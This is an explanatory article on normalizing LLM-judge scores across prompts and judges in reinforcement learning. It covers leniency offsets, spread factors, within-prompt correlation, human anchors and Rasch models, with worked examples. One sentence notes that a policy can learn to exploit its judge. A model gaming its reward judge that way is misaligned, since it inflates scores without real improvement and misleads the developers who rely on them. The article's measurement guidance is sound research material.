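# Normalizing LLM-judge scores across prompts of differing difficulty and judge leniency

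## What a judge score is made of

In the reinforcement learning of language models, score normalization converts a judge's raw scores into a training signal that treats different prompts fairly. The judge is a language model that scores a response to a prompt, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). Normalization matters because a 7 for an email and a 7 for a mathematical proof may not represent the same quality. Proofs may be harder to write well than emails. The judge may also score emails more generously, or use more of its scale on one task than on the other.

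### The training loop

In each training step, the policy, the language model being trained, writes several responses to each prompt in a batch. The responses to one prompt make up a response group. The judge scores each response, and that score, sometimes rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the reward. An algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage, a signed number that sets how strongly the update makes the response more or less likely. The updated policy then answers the next batch of prompts.

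In simplified form, the update moves the policy's parameters in this direction:

average over responses of (advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the response)

Doubling a response's advantage doubles its contribution to the gradient. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) calls this multiplier the gradient coefficient and treats pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as different choices of it. In pretraining the coefficient is 1 for every token, whatever the quality of the text. In reinforcement learning it depends on the reward, so any quirk of the judge's scale can affect it too.

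Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, ran this loop in medicine and in science, with about 20,000 prompts for each. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses per prompt, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged them. They updated the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each response's reward with the others in its group. Group size varies between projects, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used eight responses in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*.

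### From rubric verdicts to one number

Gunjal and colleagues have a language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt and label each item by importance. In one version of their method, the judge checks the items one at a time and answers yes or no. The reward is the total weight of satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items. The weights are 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall the response should avoid.

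This made-up rubric for an apology email has four weighted criteria, fewer than a real rubric would have. The email apologizes (essential, 1.0), closes warmly (optional, 0.3) and avoids blaming the customer (pitfall, 0.9), but it omits the refund date (important, 0.7). It earns 2.2 of a possible 2.9, which is 0.76, or 7.6 on a scale of 0 to 10.

Other projects vary this scheme. Zhang and colleagues allow negative weights and divide by the sum of the positive weights alone, so a response that meets mostly negative criteria can score below zero. They also tried rating each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of True or False. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) also gives partial credit, from zero up to each criterion's full weight, and its training code clips the normalized total to the range 0 to 1.

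A judge can also read the entire rubric and return a single overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results this way, with a rating from 1 to 10. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a finer variant on a 1-to-5 scale, which computes the expected rating from the probabilities that the judge assigns to its top candidate ratings. A response can then score 3.6 even though the judge's scale has only whole numbers.

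### Four prompts as a running example

The following invented scores are for a small training batch of four prompts, with four responses to each. The judge scores each response from 0 to 10.

| Prompt | Task | Feature | Scores | Group mean | Group standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Email | Generous judge | 8, 9, 9, 10 | 9 | 0.71 |
| B | Proof | Strict judge | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.71 |
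| C | Code review | Wide spread | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.24 |
| D | Summary | Near tie | 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7.25 | 0.43 |

Each standard deviation is a population value, calculated by adding up the squared deviations from the group mean, dividing by four, and taking the square root. For the code review, the deviations are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 20, so the standard deviation is √(20/4), or about 2.24.

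The worst email scores 8, the same as the best code review, while the best proof scores 3. But the email scores are the proof scores with 7 added to each, so the judge separates the four emails exactly as it separates the four proofs.

### Offset, spread, quality and noise

A simple model accounts for scores like these:

score = leniency offset + spread factor × true quality + noise, cut off at the ends of the scale

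*True quality* is how good a response really is, on one scale for all tasks, and it can't be observed directly. It helps to set zero at a merely adequate response, so that better responses have positive quality and worse ones have negative quality. A prompt is more *difficult* when the current policy's responses to it have lower true quality on average. Difficulty therefore depends on both the prompt and the policy, and it falls as the policy learns the task.

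The *leniency offset* is the score that an adequate response receives. If an adequate email gets 9 and an adequate proof gets 2, the judge is seven points more lenient on emails. More generally, leniency is how much higher the judge scores a prompt or topic than it would score the same quality elsewhere. Quality needs a fixed zero, here an adequate response, because when two prompts have different spread factors, the gap between their scores depends on the quality being compared.

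Offsets can be large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score the same 977 Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1000. The judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. All 12 judges correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

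A single judge's offset can also vary from task to task. On four sets of English school essays in the same study, Qwen3-32B scored below the trained human raters by 23.4, 8.0, 31.6 and 1.1 percent of the score range. The two human raters of each set differed by 1 percent or less. The sets have different rubrics as well as different topics, so these figures don't show what caused the variation. On the Brazilian essays, where all eight prompts shared one rubric, changes in a judge's severity from prompt to prompt accounted for only 1 percent of the score variance. This suggests that the rubric affects the offset more than the topic does, but the evidence is weak because the English and Brazilian essays also differ in language and type of exam.

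The *spread factor* is the number of score points the judge gives on a certain prompt per unit of true quality difference. The code review scores in the running example fit a spread factor of 2 if the responses are one unit of quality apart, but they fit a spread factor of 1 equally well if the responses are two units apart. The width of a group's scores therefore depends on both the judge's spread factor and how much the responses differ in quality.

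In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of judges for research-level mathematics, judges built on GPT-OSS models used a broad part of the 1 to 10 scale, while those built on Qwen models scored the same pool of solutions close to 10. Sunkavalli found that a judge's use of the scale also depends on the task. On two of the four English essay sets, all 11 available judges compressed the scale, scoring weak essays higher and strong ones lower than human raters did. One set showed no compression, and on a set of long narrative essays the pattern reversed. Errors in the human ratings could make judges appear to compress the scale when they don't, so Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater.

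*Noise* is whatever remains in the score after offset, spread and quality. Some of it changes on every call to the judge. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that scores fluctuate with the decoding seed, the random number used to sample the judge's words. Averaging several calls reduces this part, but it doesn't reduce the offset or the noise that persists across calls, such as when a judge marks down one particular essay each time it scores it. In Sunkavalli's breakdown of the Brazilian scores, variation between repeated calls accounts for 7.8 percent of the variance, and lasting disagreements between judges over particular essays account for 14.3 percent.

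The *cut-off* comes last. Suppose the rest of the formula gives 10.4 for one email and 11.5 for another. Both receive a 10, so the email that scored 10 in group A may be better than its score suggests. Generous judges often reach this limit. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that responses people preferred mostly scored above 8 on a ten-point scale, and rejected responses scored only slightly lower. Judges that return whole numbers lose further detail to rounding.

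Psychometrics, the study of measurement through tests and ratings, has long used models of this kind. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fits one to the ratings that 17 open-weight judges gave to 1,600 news summaries. In the model, the log-odds of one rating over the next lower rating equal the summary's quality, minus the rater's severity, minus the severity of the dimension being rated (such as coherence), minus a threshold for that step of the scale. Severity is leniency with the sign reversed. The model has no spread factor, so quality counts equally for every rater.

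*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models the judge's impression as true quality plus noise, then divides that impression into score bands. A separate parameter for each wording of the judge prompt controls how cleanly that wording separates good responses from bad. The linear formula above is cruder than these models, but it lets both the offset and the spread factor vary with the training prompt, which a batch of mixed tasks requires. Subtracting the group mean, dividing by the standard deviation and converting to ranks each remove a different part of the formula.

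### Hard prompts and strict judges

A low group mean can come from a strict judge or from low-quality responses, and both can produce identical scores, as the proofs in group B show. With a spread factor of 1 and no noise, a strict judge with an offset of 2 gives proofs with true qualities of −1, 0, 0 and 1 the scores 1, 2, 2 and 3. A judge that is as generous with proofs as with emails, with an offset of 9, gives the same scores to proofs with true qualities of −8, −7, −7 and −6.

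We assume a strict judge in the running example, so the policy's proofs are about as good as its emails. If the proof prompts were hard instead, the proofs would be far worse, and the policy would have much more to learn from them. The same ambiguity exists for any prompt, because raising the true quality of every response by some amount and lowering the offset by that amount times the spread factor leaves every score unchanged. Resolving it requires outside information, such as human ratings, because more scores from the same judge on the same responses cannot help.

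### Why two prompts need not share a scale

The most visible reason is that rubrics differ from prompt to prompt. Gunjal and colleagues write that dividing by the total weight makes rewards "comparable across prompts" whose rubrics have different numbers of items or weights. This gives every prompt the same range but doesn't make the items equally hard to satisfy, so an email rubric full of easy items will yield high scores for ordinary emails.

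The number of items also changes the spread factor. With equal weights, one missed item lowers the score by 1.43 points out of 10 on a seven-item rubric and by 0.5 points on a twenty-item rubric. According to *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), prompts with more criteria typically pose harder evaluation problems, so rubric length and prompt difficulty may rise together.

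A fixed scale of 1 to 10 in the judge's instructions helps less than one might expect. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* replaced its judge prompt with two alternatives, one asking for a grade from 0 to 7 and one asking only whether a solution was correct, and averaged 64 calls per solution for each GPT-OSS judge. The score scales changed, but the order of the solutions stayed much the same, with rank correlations above 0.9 between the orderings.

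For reward models the lack of a common scale has a mathematical cause. A reward model also scores responses, but it is a network with a numerical output, and its usual training data are human choices between two responses to the same prompt. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the standard training rule from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons:

probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

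Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and training minimizes −log σ(r₁ − r₂) whenever people chose response 1. Adding a constant c to both scores doesn't change their difference, since (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. Whether two emails score 10 and 9 or two proofs score 3 and 2, the predicted probability that people choose the higher-scored response is σ(1), about 0.73. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proves more generally that adding any amount to all of one prompt's scores leaves the loss, the pairwise accuracy and the ranking within that prompt unchanged, even if each prompt gets a different amount. The training data therefore don't constrain a reward model's per-prompt offsets.

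In practice the offsets are more predictable than this result requires. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models and averaged each model's rewards on each prompt. For one reward model, a linear predictor given only a numerical representation of the prompt text explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance in these averages on held-out prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses. They speculate that training on many prompts with few responses each pushes a reward model toward a single scale. A predictable average could still reflect difficulty, leniency or both.

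A reward model trained on absolute ratings is not free to shift all of a prompt's scores by a constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared error between scores and human ratings into the error within each prompt and the error in the prompt's mean, which such a shift changes. They trained otherwise matched reward models with and without the mean term, then kept the top-scoring 30 percent of responses across 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the model with the mean term selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points higher on a scale of 0 to 4. The model without it was slightly better at ordering two responses to the same prompt, with accuracy of 0.761 against 0.753.

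## Measuring how much of the score variation lies between prompts

The first step in choosing a normalization is to measure how much a judge's scores vary between prompts and how much they vary among responses to the same prompt. Only differences among responses to the same prompt tell the policy which of them was better. *Between-prompt variance* is the variance of the prompts' mean scores. *Within-prompt variance* is the variance of scores around their own prompt's mean, averaged over prompts. When every prompt has the same number of responses,

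total variance = variance of the group means + average variance within groups

In the running example, the group means of 9, 2, 5 and 7.25 have a variance of 6.9. The variances within the groups are 0.5 for the emails, 0.5 for the proofs, 5 for the code reviews and 0.19 for the summaries, and their average is 1.5. The total variance is 8.4, so 82 percent of it lies between prompts. The code reviews account for about four fifths of the within-prompt variance.

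This simple share is too high when groups are small, because the means of small groups differ by chance even if the prompt has no effect on the scores. With many prompts and no prompt effect, the calculation would still put about 25 percent of the variance between prompts for groups of four, and 50 percent for groups of two. The *intraclass correlation* removes this excess:

between-prompt share = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1) × W)

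Here n is the number of responses per prompt. W is the average group variance, computed with n − 1 instead of n in the denominator. B is n times the variance of the group means, computed with the number of prompts minus one in the denominator. In the example, B = 36.56 and W = 2.06, which gives a share of 81 percent. The correction is small because the group means are far apart. If prompts have no effect, the estimate can fall slightly below zero. A confidence interval should come from resampling prompts together with all their responses, since responses to the same prompt aren't independent.

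### What data the measurement needs

The calculation needs several responses to each prompt, which the response groups from training already provide. The responses should come from the current policy, because a pool that mixes strong and weak models has larger quality differences within each prompt, and the judge will seem better at ranking responses than it will be in training.

Measuring the between-prompt share also takes repeated judge calls on the same response, because within-prompt variance includes the judge's noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions in 50 repeated trials. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3 percent of the score variance, and noise between repeated calls for the other 44.7 percent. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score had a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.2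 points. Competing responses differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points on average.

Suppose the judge in the running example had the same noise, with a variance of 0.36. The code review scores have a variance of 6.67 (with n − 1 in the denominator), so almost all of their spread would reflect lasting differences. The email scores have a variance of 0.67, and noise would account for more than half of it. The summary scores have a variance of 0.25, less than noise alone would produce on average, so the fourth summary's score of 8 would be no evidence that it is better than the others.

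Finally, the measurement needs some trusted labels, such as human ratings or known correct answers. Without them, the variance split shows where the judge's scores differ but not whether the judge ranks responses correctly. Labels also help separate difficulty from leniency in the between-prompt variance.

### How large the share is in practice

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the between-prompt share of score variation on HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two public sets of responses that people rated for helpfulness. They had two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate each response ten times, and used the average as its score. On HelpSteer, the share was 0.60 for Sonnet and 0.55 for Haiku, compared with 0.26 for the human ratings. On HelpSteer2, it was 0.46 for Sonnet and 0.50 for Haiku, compared with about zero for the human ratings. Six reward models had shares of 0.34 to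 0.64 on HelpSteer2.

Thus, a much larger share of the variation was between prompts in the judges' scores than in the human ratings. Noise in the human ratings explains part of the gap on HelpSteer, where only one person rated each response, because random rating errors add to the variation within prompts. Correcting for these errors raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable a single rater is assumed to be. On HelpSteer2, the corrected human share stays near zero. The two datasets differ in their raters, rating procedures and sources of responses, and the study doesn't show which of these explains the difference in human shares.

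The share also depends on the mix of prompts. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compares MT-Bench, a varied set of questions, with MindEval, a set of simulated therapy sessions. On MT-Bench, differences between scenarios were the largest source of variance in individual scores. On MindEval, where all scenarios use the same rubrics, this variance was 10 to 100 times smaller. A training batch that mixes emails, proofs and code reviews is probably more like MT-Bench than MindEval.

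A high share doesn't by itself mean the judge is bad, because a prompt's offset affects the share but not the order of its responses. Converting the scores to a different scale can also change the share, even if all the scores stay in the same order. When Llama-3.1-70B judged HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a share of 0.32 for its expected ratings and 0.46 after converting them to ranks.

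### Why overall agreement can hide poor ranking

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted labels across all prompts and responses at once. This overall correlation combines agreement about prompts with agreement about responses. For judge scores S, labels L and prompts X, the law of total covariance states that

Cov(S, L) = Cov(E[S | X], E[L | X]) + E[Cov(S, L | X)]

The first term is the covariance between the prompts' mean scores and their mean labels. The second is the average covariance between scores and labels among responses to the same prompt. Dividing both sides by the standard deviations of S and L gives

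overall correlation = √(b_S × b_L) × between-prompt correlation + √(w_S × w_L) × within-prompt correlation

where b_S and b_L are the between-prompt shares of the variance in scores and labels, and w_S and w_L are the within-prompt shares. All four are the simple shares, without the small-group correction. When most of the variance lies between prompts, the within-prompt correlation has little weight in the total.

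Suppose a second rater gives the 16 responses in the running example the same scores as the judge, but in reverse order within each group. The second rater gives the judge's worst email a 10 and its best an 8. The two raters agree perfectly on the group means, but their within-prompt correlation is −0.98. Their overall correlation is 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × (−0.98), or about 0.64. This would look like decent agreement, even though training on the two raters' scores would push the policy in nearly opposite directions.

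There are two common ways to calculate a within-prompt correlation. One, described in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024), is to compute a correlation for each prompt and average the results. The other is to subtract each prompt's mean from its scores and labels, then pool the deviations from all prompts into a single correlation, as the formula above requires. Pooling gives more weight to prompts with a wide spread, so the code reviews would largely determine the result in the running example. Averaging counts each prompt equally, but it can't use a prompt whose responses all have the same score.

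### Landesberg's test of judge-based selection

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested whether a judge could pick the best of four responses to the same prompt, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and each response also had a reference label from 0 to 1.

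Between-prompt differences made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the labels. If these are simple shares, the small-group correction would lower them to about 65 and 75 percent. The scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 overall, but the pooled within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. By the formula above, agreement about prompts contributes 0.41 of the overall 0.47, and agreement about responses contributes 0.06.

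Landesberg measured the judge's usefulness by *recovery*, the improvement from choosing the judge's top-scored response instead of a random one, divided by the improvement from always choosing the response with the best label. Recovery was 21.0 percent. The judge found the best response for 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent for a random choice among four responses when only one is best.

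Recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, here 27 percent, if scores and labels followed normal distributions with a linear relationship and no ties. But the judge used only about 20 different values, and its *tie rate*, the share of response pairs for the same prompt that receive equal scores, was 66.5 percent, compared with 16.1 percent for the labels. When both the scores and the labels differed, the judge favored the better response 67.6 percent of the time.

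Averaging five scores per response broke many of these ties but improved selection only slightly. In a sample of 500 prompts, the share with a tie for the top score fell from 99 to 29 percent, while accuracy rose from 48.4 to 51.4 percent. Ties also occur with newer judges. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's data, 27 percent of pairs were tied for one Claude judge and 36 percent for the other, even after averaging ten ratings.

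### When direct comparisons helped

Landesberg also had the judge compare two responses directly instead of scoring them separately. On 7,000 matched pairs, this reduced the tie rate from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response. Separate scoring had produced ties in 3,662 pairs for which the labels showed a preference. When the judge compared these pairs directly, it almost always chose a winner, with an accuracy of 78.5 percent, so it could distinguish many responses it had scored equally.

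The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four responses per prompt, where the judge compared all six possible pairs. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2 percent with separate scores and 12.3 percent with comparisons, which used 2.4 times as many tokens. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, recovery was 79.8 percent with scores and 68.6 percent with comparisons. Comparisons did better in a larger test on 3,741 prompts, with recovery of 51.3 percent against 20.7 percent, but hardly any of those prompts had all six comparisons. These results don't support replacing scores with comparisons in every case.

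### Other judges and other data

Landesberg repeated the scoring test with five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tie rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
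| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower than the overall one for every judge, but it varied greatly among judges. Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but a lower within-prompt correlation, so the two measures can rank judges differently.

Recalibrating each judge's scores with an increasing curve that mapped them to the labels raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average, but lowered recovery by only 0.3 percentage points. An increasing function can't reverse the order of two scores, so applying the same one to every prompt can't correct a judge's ranking errors.

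The gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations was smaller, at 0.38 versus 0.30, on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, where each answer was labeled correct or incorrect. Only 30 percent of the label variance lay between problems. This fits the formula, since agreement about prompts has less weight when the labels vary mostly within prompts.

A small pilot that sampled four responses from a single model for each of 24 prompts came closest to training conditions. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with labels from GPT-5.2, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was only 2.2 percent. With so few prompts, these figures are very uncertain. The choice of responses can also make a judge look much better. When Landesberg added deliberately bad responses to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose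 from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, although the judge was no better at ranking the original four.

### Limits of the evidence

This single-author study tests selection with a fixed judge, so it doesn't show how these scores would affect training. If the errors are random, a weak within-prompt correlation might only slow learning, because training averages over many prompts. Consistent errors, such as a preference for a certain style, would not average out. The four responses in the main test also differ from a normal response group, because three came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them with a different system prompt, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model.

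The source of the reference labels is also uncertain. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same benchmark, with 4,961 Arena prompts and a similar set of five policies, and names the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as the source of the labels. If the later study reused those labels, the 81 percent between-prompt share may partly reflect GPT-5's own leniency toward some prompts. However, a correlation of only 0.47 would be surprising if the same version of GPT-5 produced both the scores and the labels, so it is unclear which models produced them. The mathematics test avoids this problem because its labels record correctness, and its correlation was also lower within prompts than overall.

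## Telling a hard prompt from a strict judge

Leaving aside noise and the limits of the scale, a prompt's group mean is

group mean = leniency offset + spread factor × average true quality

The judge's scores reveal only this sum, so the proofs' mean of 2 in the running example could reflect either a strict judge or poor proofs. More scores from the same judge can't show which.

Changes over time are easier to interpret. Suppose the mean score on a fixed set of proof prompts rises from 2 to 3 during training, while the judge and its instructions stay the same. The offset cancels out of the difference, so the extra point reflects better proofs unless the policy has learned to exploit the judge.

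### When the difference matters

The distinction matters when a decision depends on comparing scores across prompts. A developer who filters out prompts with a mean below 3 as too hard would discard the proofs in the running example, although they are about as good as the emails. A curriculum that orders prompts from easy to hard by mean score would make the same mistake and leave the proofs until last. A progress report by topic would show 9 for emails and 2 for proofs, which a reader could easily mistake for a gap in ability.

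Subtracting the group mean turns both the email and proof scores into −1, 0, 0 and 1, so it no longer matters whether the proofs are hard or the judge is strict. However, subtraction removes only the offset, so differences in the spread factor remain.

### Anchors and human scores

An *anchor* is a response of known quality. If a developer has the judge score an adequate proof and it gets a 2, the offset for proofs is about 2. If it gets a 9, the policy's proofs must be poor. A second anchor gives the spread factor. If the second proof is two units better and scores three points higher, the factor is 1.5 points per unit. Each topic needs several anchors, since the judge may misjudge any one. The method works only if the judge treats anchors like the policy's responses, which it may not do if the anchors have a different style or length. Someone must also decide what counts as equally good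 work on different topics.

Another option is to have people score a sample of the policy's responses from each topic. Here is an invented example with two topics:

| Topic | Human mean | Judge mean | Judge's offset from human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Contracts | 6 | 5 | −1 |

Subtracting 2 from the recipe scores and adding 1 to the contract scores brings both means to 6. If the human means had been 8 and 5 instead, both offsets would be zero, and the three-point gap would reflect difficulty. This assumes the human raters are equally strict on both topics, but lawyers rating contracts may be harsher than home cooks rating recipes.

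The standard error of an offset is the standard deviation of the judge-minus-human differences divided by the square root of the sample size. If that standard deviation is 1.5 points, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.5 points with 30 responses per topic and about 0.9 with 10. Either sample is large enough to detect the three-point gap between the offsets in the table, but neither could reliably detect a gap of half a point.

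Sunkavalli tested this kind of correction on the Brazilian essays, which have a 1000-point scale. Without correction, the typical error (root mean square) against the human scores was 191 points. Subtracting an offset estimated from ten human-scored essays reduced it to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. A linear correction, which also adjusts the spread, reached 154, but its advantage over the simple offset could be due to chance. Matching the entire distribution of scores overfitted the sample and gave an error of 178. Every correction left most of the error in place, because an offset can't fix a judge's disagreements with people about particular essays.

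In the same study, before any correction for its offset, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays at a pass mark of 600, judged by the human scores. Correcting with an offset estimated from 100 essays cut wrong fails to 10 percent but raised wrong passes from 1 to 16 percent.

Offsets also go out of date. On the same essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Nova 2 Lite scored 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A change like this during training would make the policy seem suddenly worse or better. Rescoring 20 fixed essays with both versions detected four of the study's five version changes at least 86 percent of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. The judges' severity also shifted when Sunkavalli replaced the rubric's five separate criteria with a single overall score, by between −0.79 and +0.41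 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge.

### Using several judges

When several judges score the same responses, differences between their mean scores show differences in leniency, because the responses' true quality is the same for every judge. Suppose one judge gives emails a mean of 9 and proofs a mean of 2, while another gives them 7 and 4. The first judge is two points more generous on emails and two points stricter on proofs. But both judges score emails higher, by five points on average, either because the emails are better or because both judges are more lenient toward emails. Adding judges would help separate these explanations only if each judge's leniency toward a topic varied independently, so that it averaged out.

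The English essays suggest that judges' strictness often varies from one essay set to another. In Sunkavalli's results, the 11 judges scored the four sets below the human ratings by an average of 24, 14, 31 and 8 percent of the score range. Nine of the judges were strictest on the third set, and nine were most lenient on the fourth. Without the human ratings, a developer who averaged the judges' scores would have underrated the third set relative to the fourth by about 22 percent of the range.

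Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlated errors in a different task, choosing the better of two responses. When they sampled the same judge several times, the correlation between its errors ranged from 0.66 to 0.97 on one benchmark. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors. These are ranking errors, so they are only indirect evidence about leniency.

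### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testing has a similar problem when different examiners mark answers to different questions. A standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) traces to Linacre's work in 1989. The model that Cong and colleagues fitted to ratings of news summaries is one version of it. The general form is

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold k

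Here the raters are the judges, and the items can be prompts or topics. All the terms are measured in log-odds. For example, with a quality of 1, an item difficulty of 0.5, a severity of −0.5 and a threshold of 0, the log-odds are 1, so the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one. With a stricter judge, whose severity is 0.5, the log-odds are 0 and the two scores are equally likely.

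The model needs linked data, meaning that judges must have some responses in common, either directly or through a chain of other judges. If one judge scores only emails and another scores only proofs, raising the first judge's severity by 1 and lowering the emails' difficulty by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. If both judges score some of the same emails and proofs, the same adjustment would change the second judge's predicted scores for the emails.

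In training data, each response from a policy answers only one prompt, so the model can't separate the response's quality from the prompt's difficulty. Exams avoid this problem because each student answers many questions, which links the questions to each other. One solution is to treat the policy as the student and define *quality* as its general ability across prompts. Difficulty then measures how hard it is for the policy to get a high score on a prompt.

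This is still not the same as true difficulty. If all the judges are strict on proofs, high scores on proofs are hard to get, and the model counts the strictness as item difficulty. Adding a judge-by-topic term doesn't solve this by itself:

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − judge-by-topic severity − threshold k

The new term is positive when a judge is stricter on a topic than its general severity and the topic's difficulty would predict. It needs a constraint, usually that it sums to zero across judges and across topics, because otherwise it could absorb the other terms. Under that constraint it measures only how judges differ from one another, and any leniency they share stays in the difficulty term. To measure shared leniency, the developer must include human raters and set their severity to zero on every topic, which again assumes that people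 are equally strict on all topics.

The same limit applies to Sunkavalli's finding that judge-by-prompt differences made up only 1 percent of the score variance on the Brazilian essays, a standard deviation of about 16 points compared with 64 for the judges' general severity. The 12 judges mostly agreed about which prompts deserved higher scores, but they could have agreed because they were all lenient on the same prompts.

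The basic model also assumes that each rater is equally severe toward everyone and that quality affects every rater's scores equally. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* says the first assumption may be unrealistic and discusses extensions that relax the second. Supporters of Rasch measurement prefer to keep the model simple. *Rating the Raters* (2026) argues that a poor fit is useful information about the raters, the items or the concept being measured, not a reason to adjust the model.

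Sunkavalli found a poor fit, because each judge's scores on the five essay criteria were more correlated than the model allows. The study therefore used the model only as a summary and checked its conclusions against raw averages. Every judge had scored every essay, and the raw averages ranked the judges in the same order as the model. A developer whose judges have all scored the same items probably doesn't need the model, which is more useful when judges have scored different but overlapping samples.

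### Which judges are lenient

Judges differ widely in leniency. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had five judges assess the same transcripts of 17 models, each handling 500 simulated customer-support requests. As a judge, GPT-5.5 passed 12 percent of transcripts on average, while Gemma-4-31B passed 29 percent. They passed 33.8 and 58.6 percent of GPT-5.4's transcripts, respectively, yet all five judges ranked that model first. The study had no human verdicts, so it can't establish which judge's pass rate was closest to correct.

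A judge's leniency also depends on its instructions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of judge model, prompt and rating scale. All of them classified answers with 92.7 to 98.3 percent accuracy, but the leniency rate, the study's measure of how far a judge leans toward accepting answers, fell from 81.3 percent with a basic prompt to 52.4 percent with a long, detailed one. On items where the human raters nearly agreed, the leniency rate ranged from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 and two other models to 100 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini may have favored the answers because another Google model wrote them.

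A judge that is lenient on one task may be strict on another. In Sunkavalli's study, Llama-3.3-70B was the only judge to score the Brazilian essays above the human average, but it scored the English essays below the human raters by an average of 19 percent of the range. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges were more lenient than human experts on 302 responses. Most of the rubric's criteria were negative, so a judge that overlooked mistakes gave higher scores. If the same judge also overlooked good features, it would give lower scores on a rubric that mainly rewards them. This could make a single judge lenient on some topics and strict on others.

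### Leniency by language and topic

The clearest evidence that leniency varies within a single judge comes from comparing scores across languages, because translation can hold quality nearly constant. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four prompted judges and four reward models score English prompts and responses and their professional translations into 22 other languages.

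On a scale of 1 to 5, the judges' average score ranged from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi, with English at 3.25. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher, especially with the reward models. The judges' instructions were also translated, which could have affected their scores, but the reward models had no instructions and showed a similar pattern. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was 0.39 points for reasoning but 0.77 for difficult chat prompts.

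These offsets barely affect comparisons within a language, but they distort any rule that uses the same cutoff for every language. One reward model scored the better response higher in 93 percent of English safety pairs and 87 percent of Ukrainian ones. With a single cutoff, it accepted 23 percent of the English responses and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones. Across the reward models and four types of task, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates averaged 33.4 percentage points.

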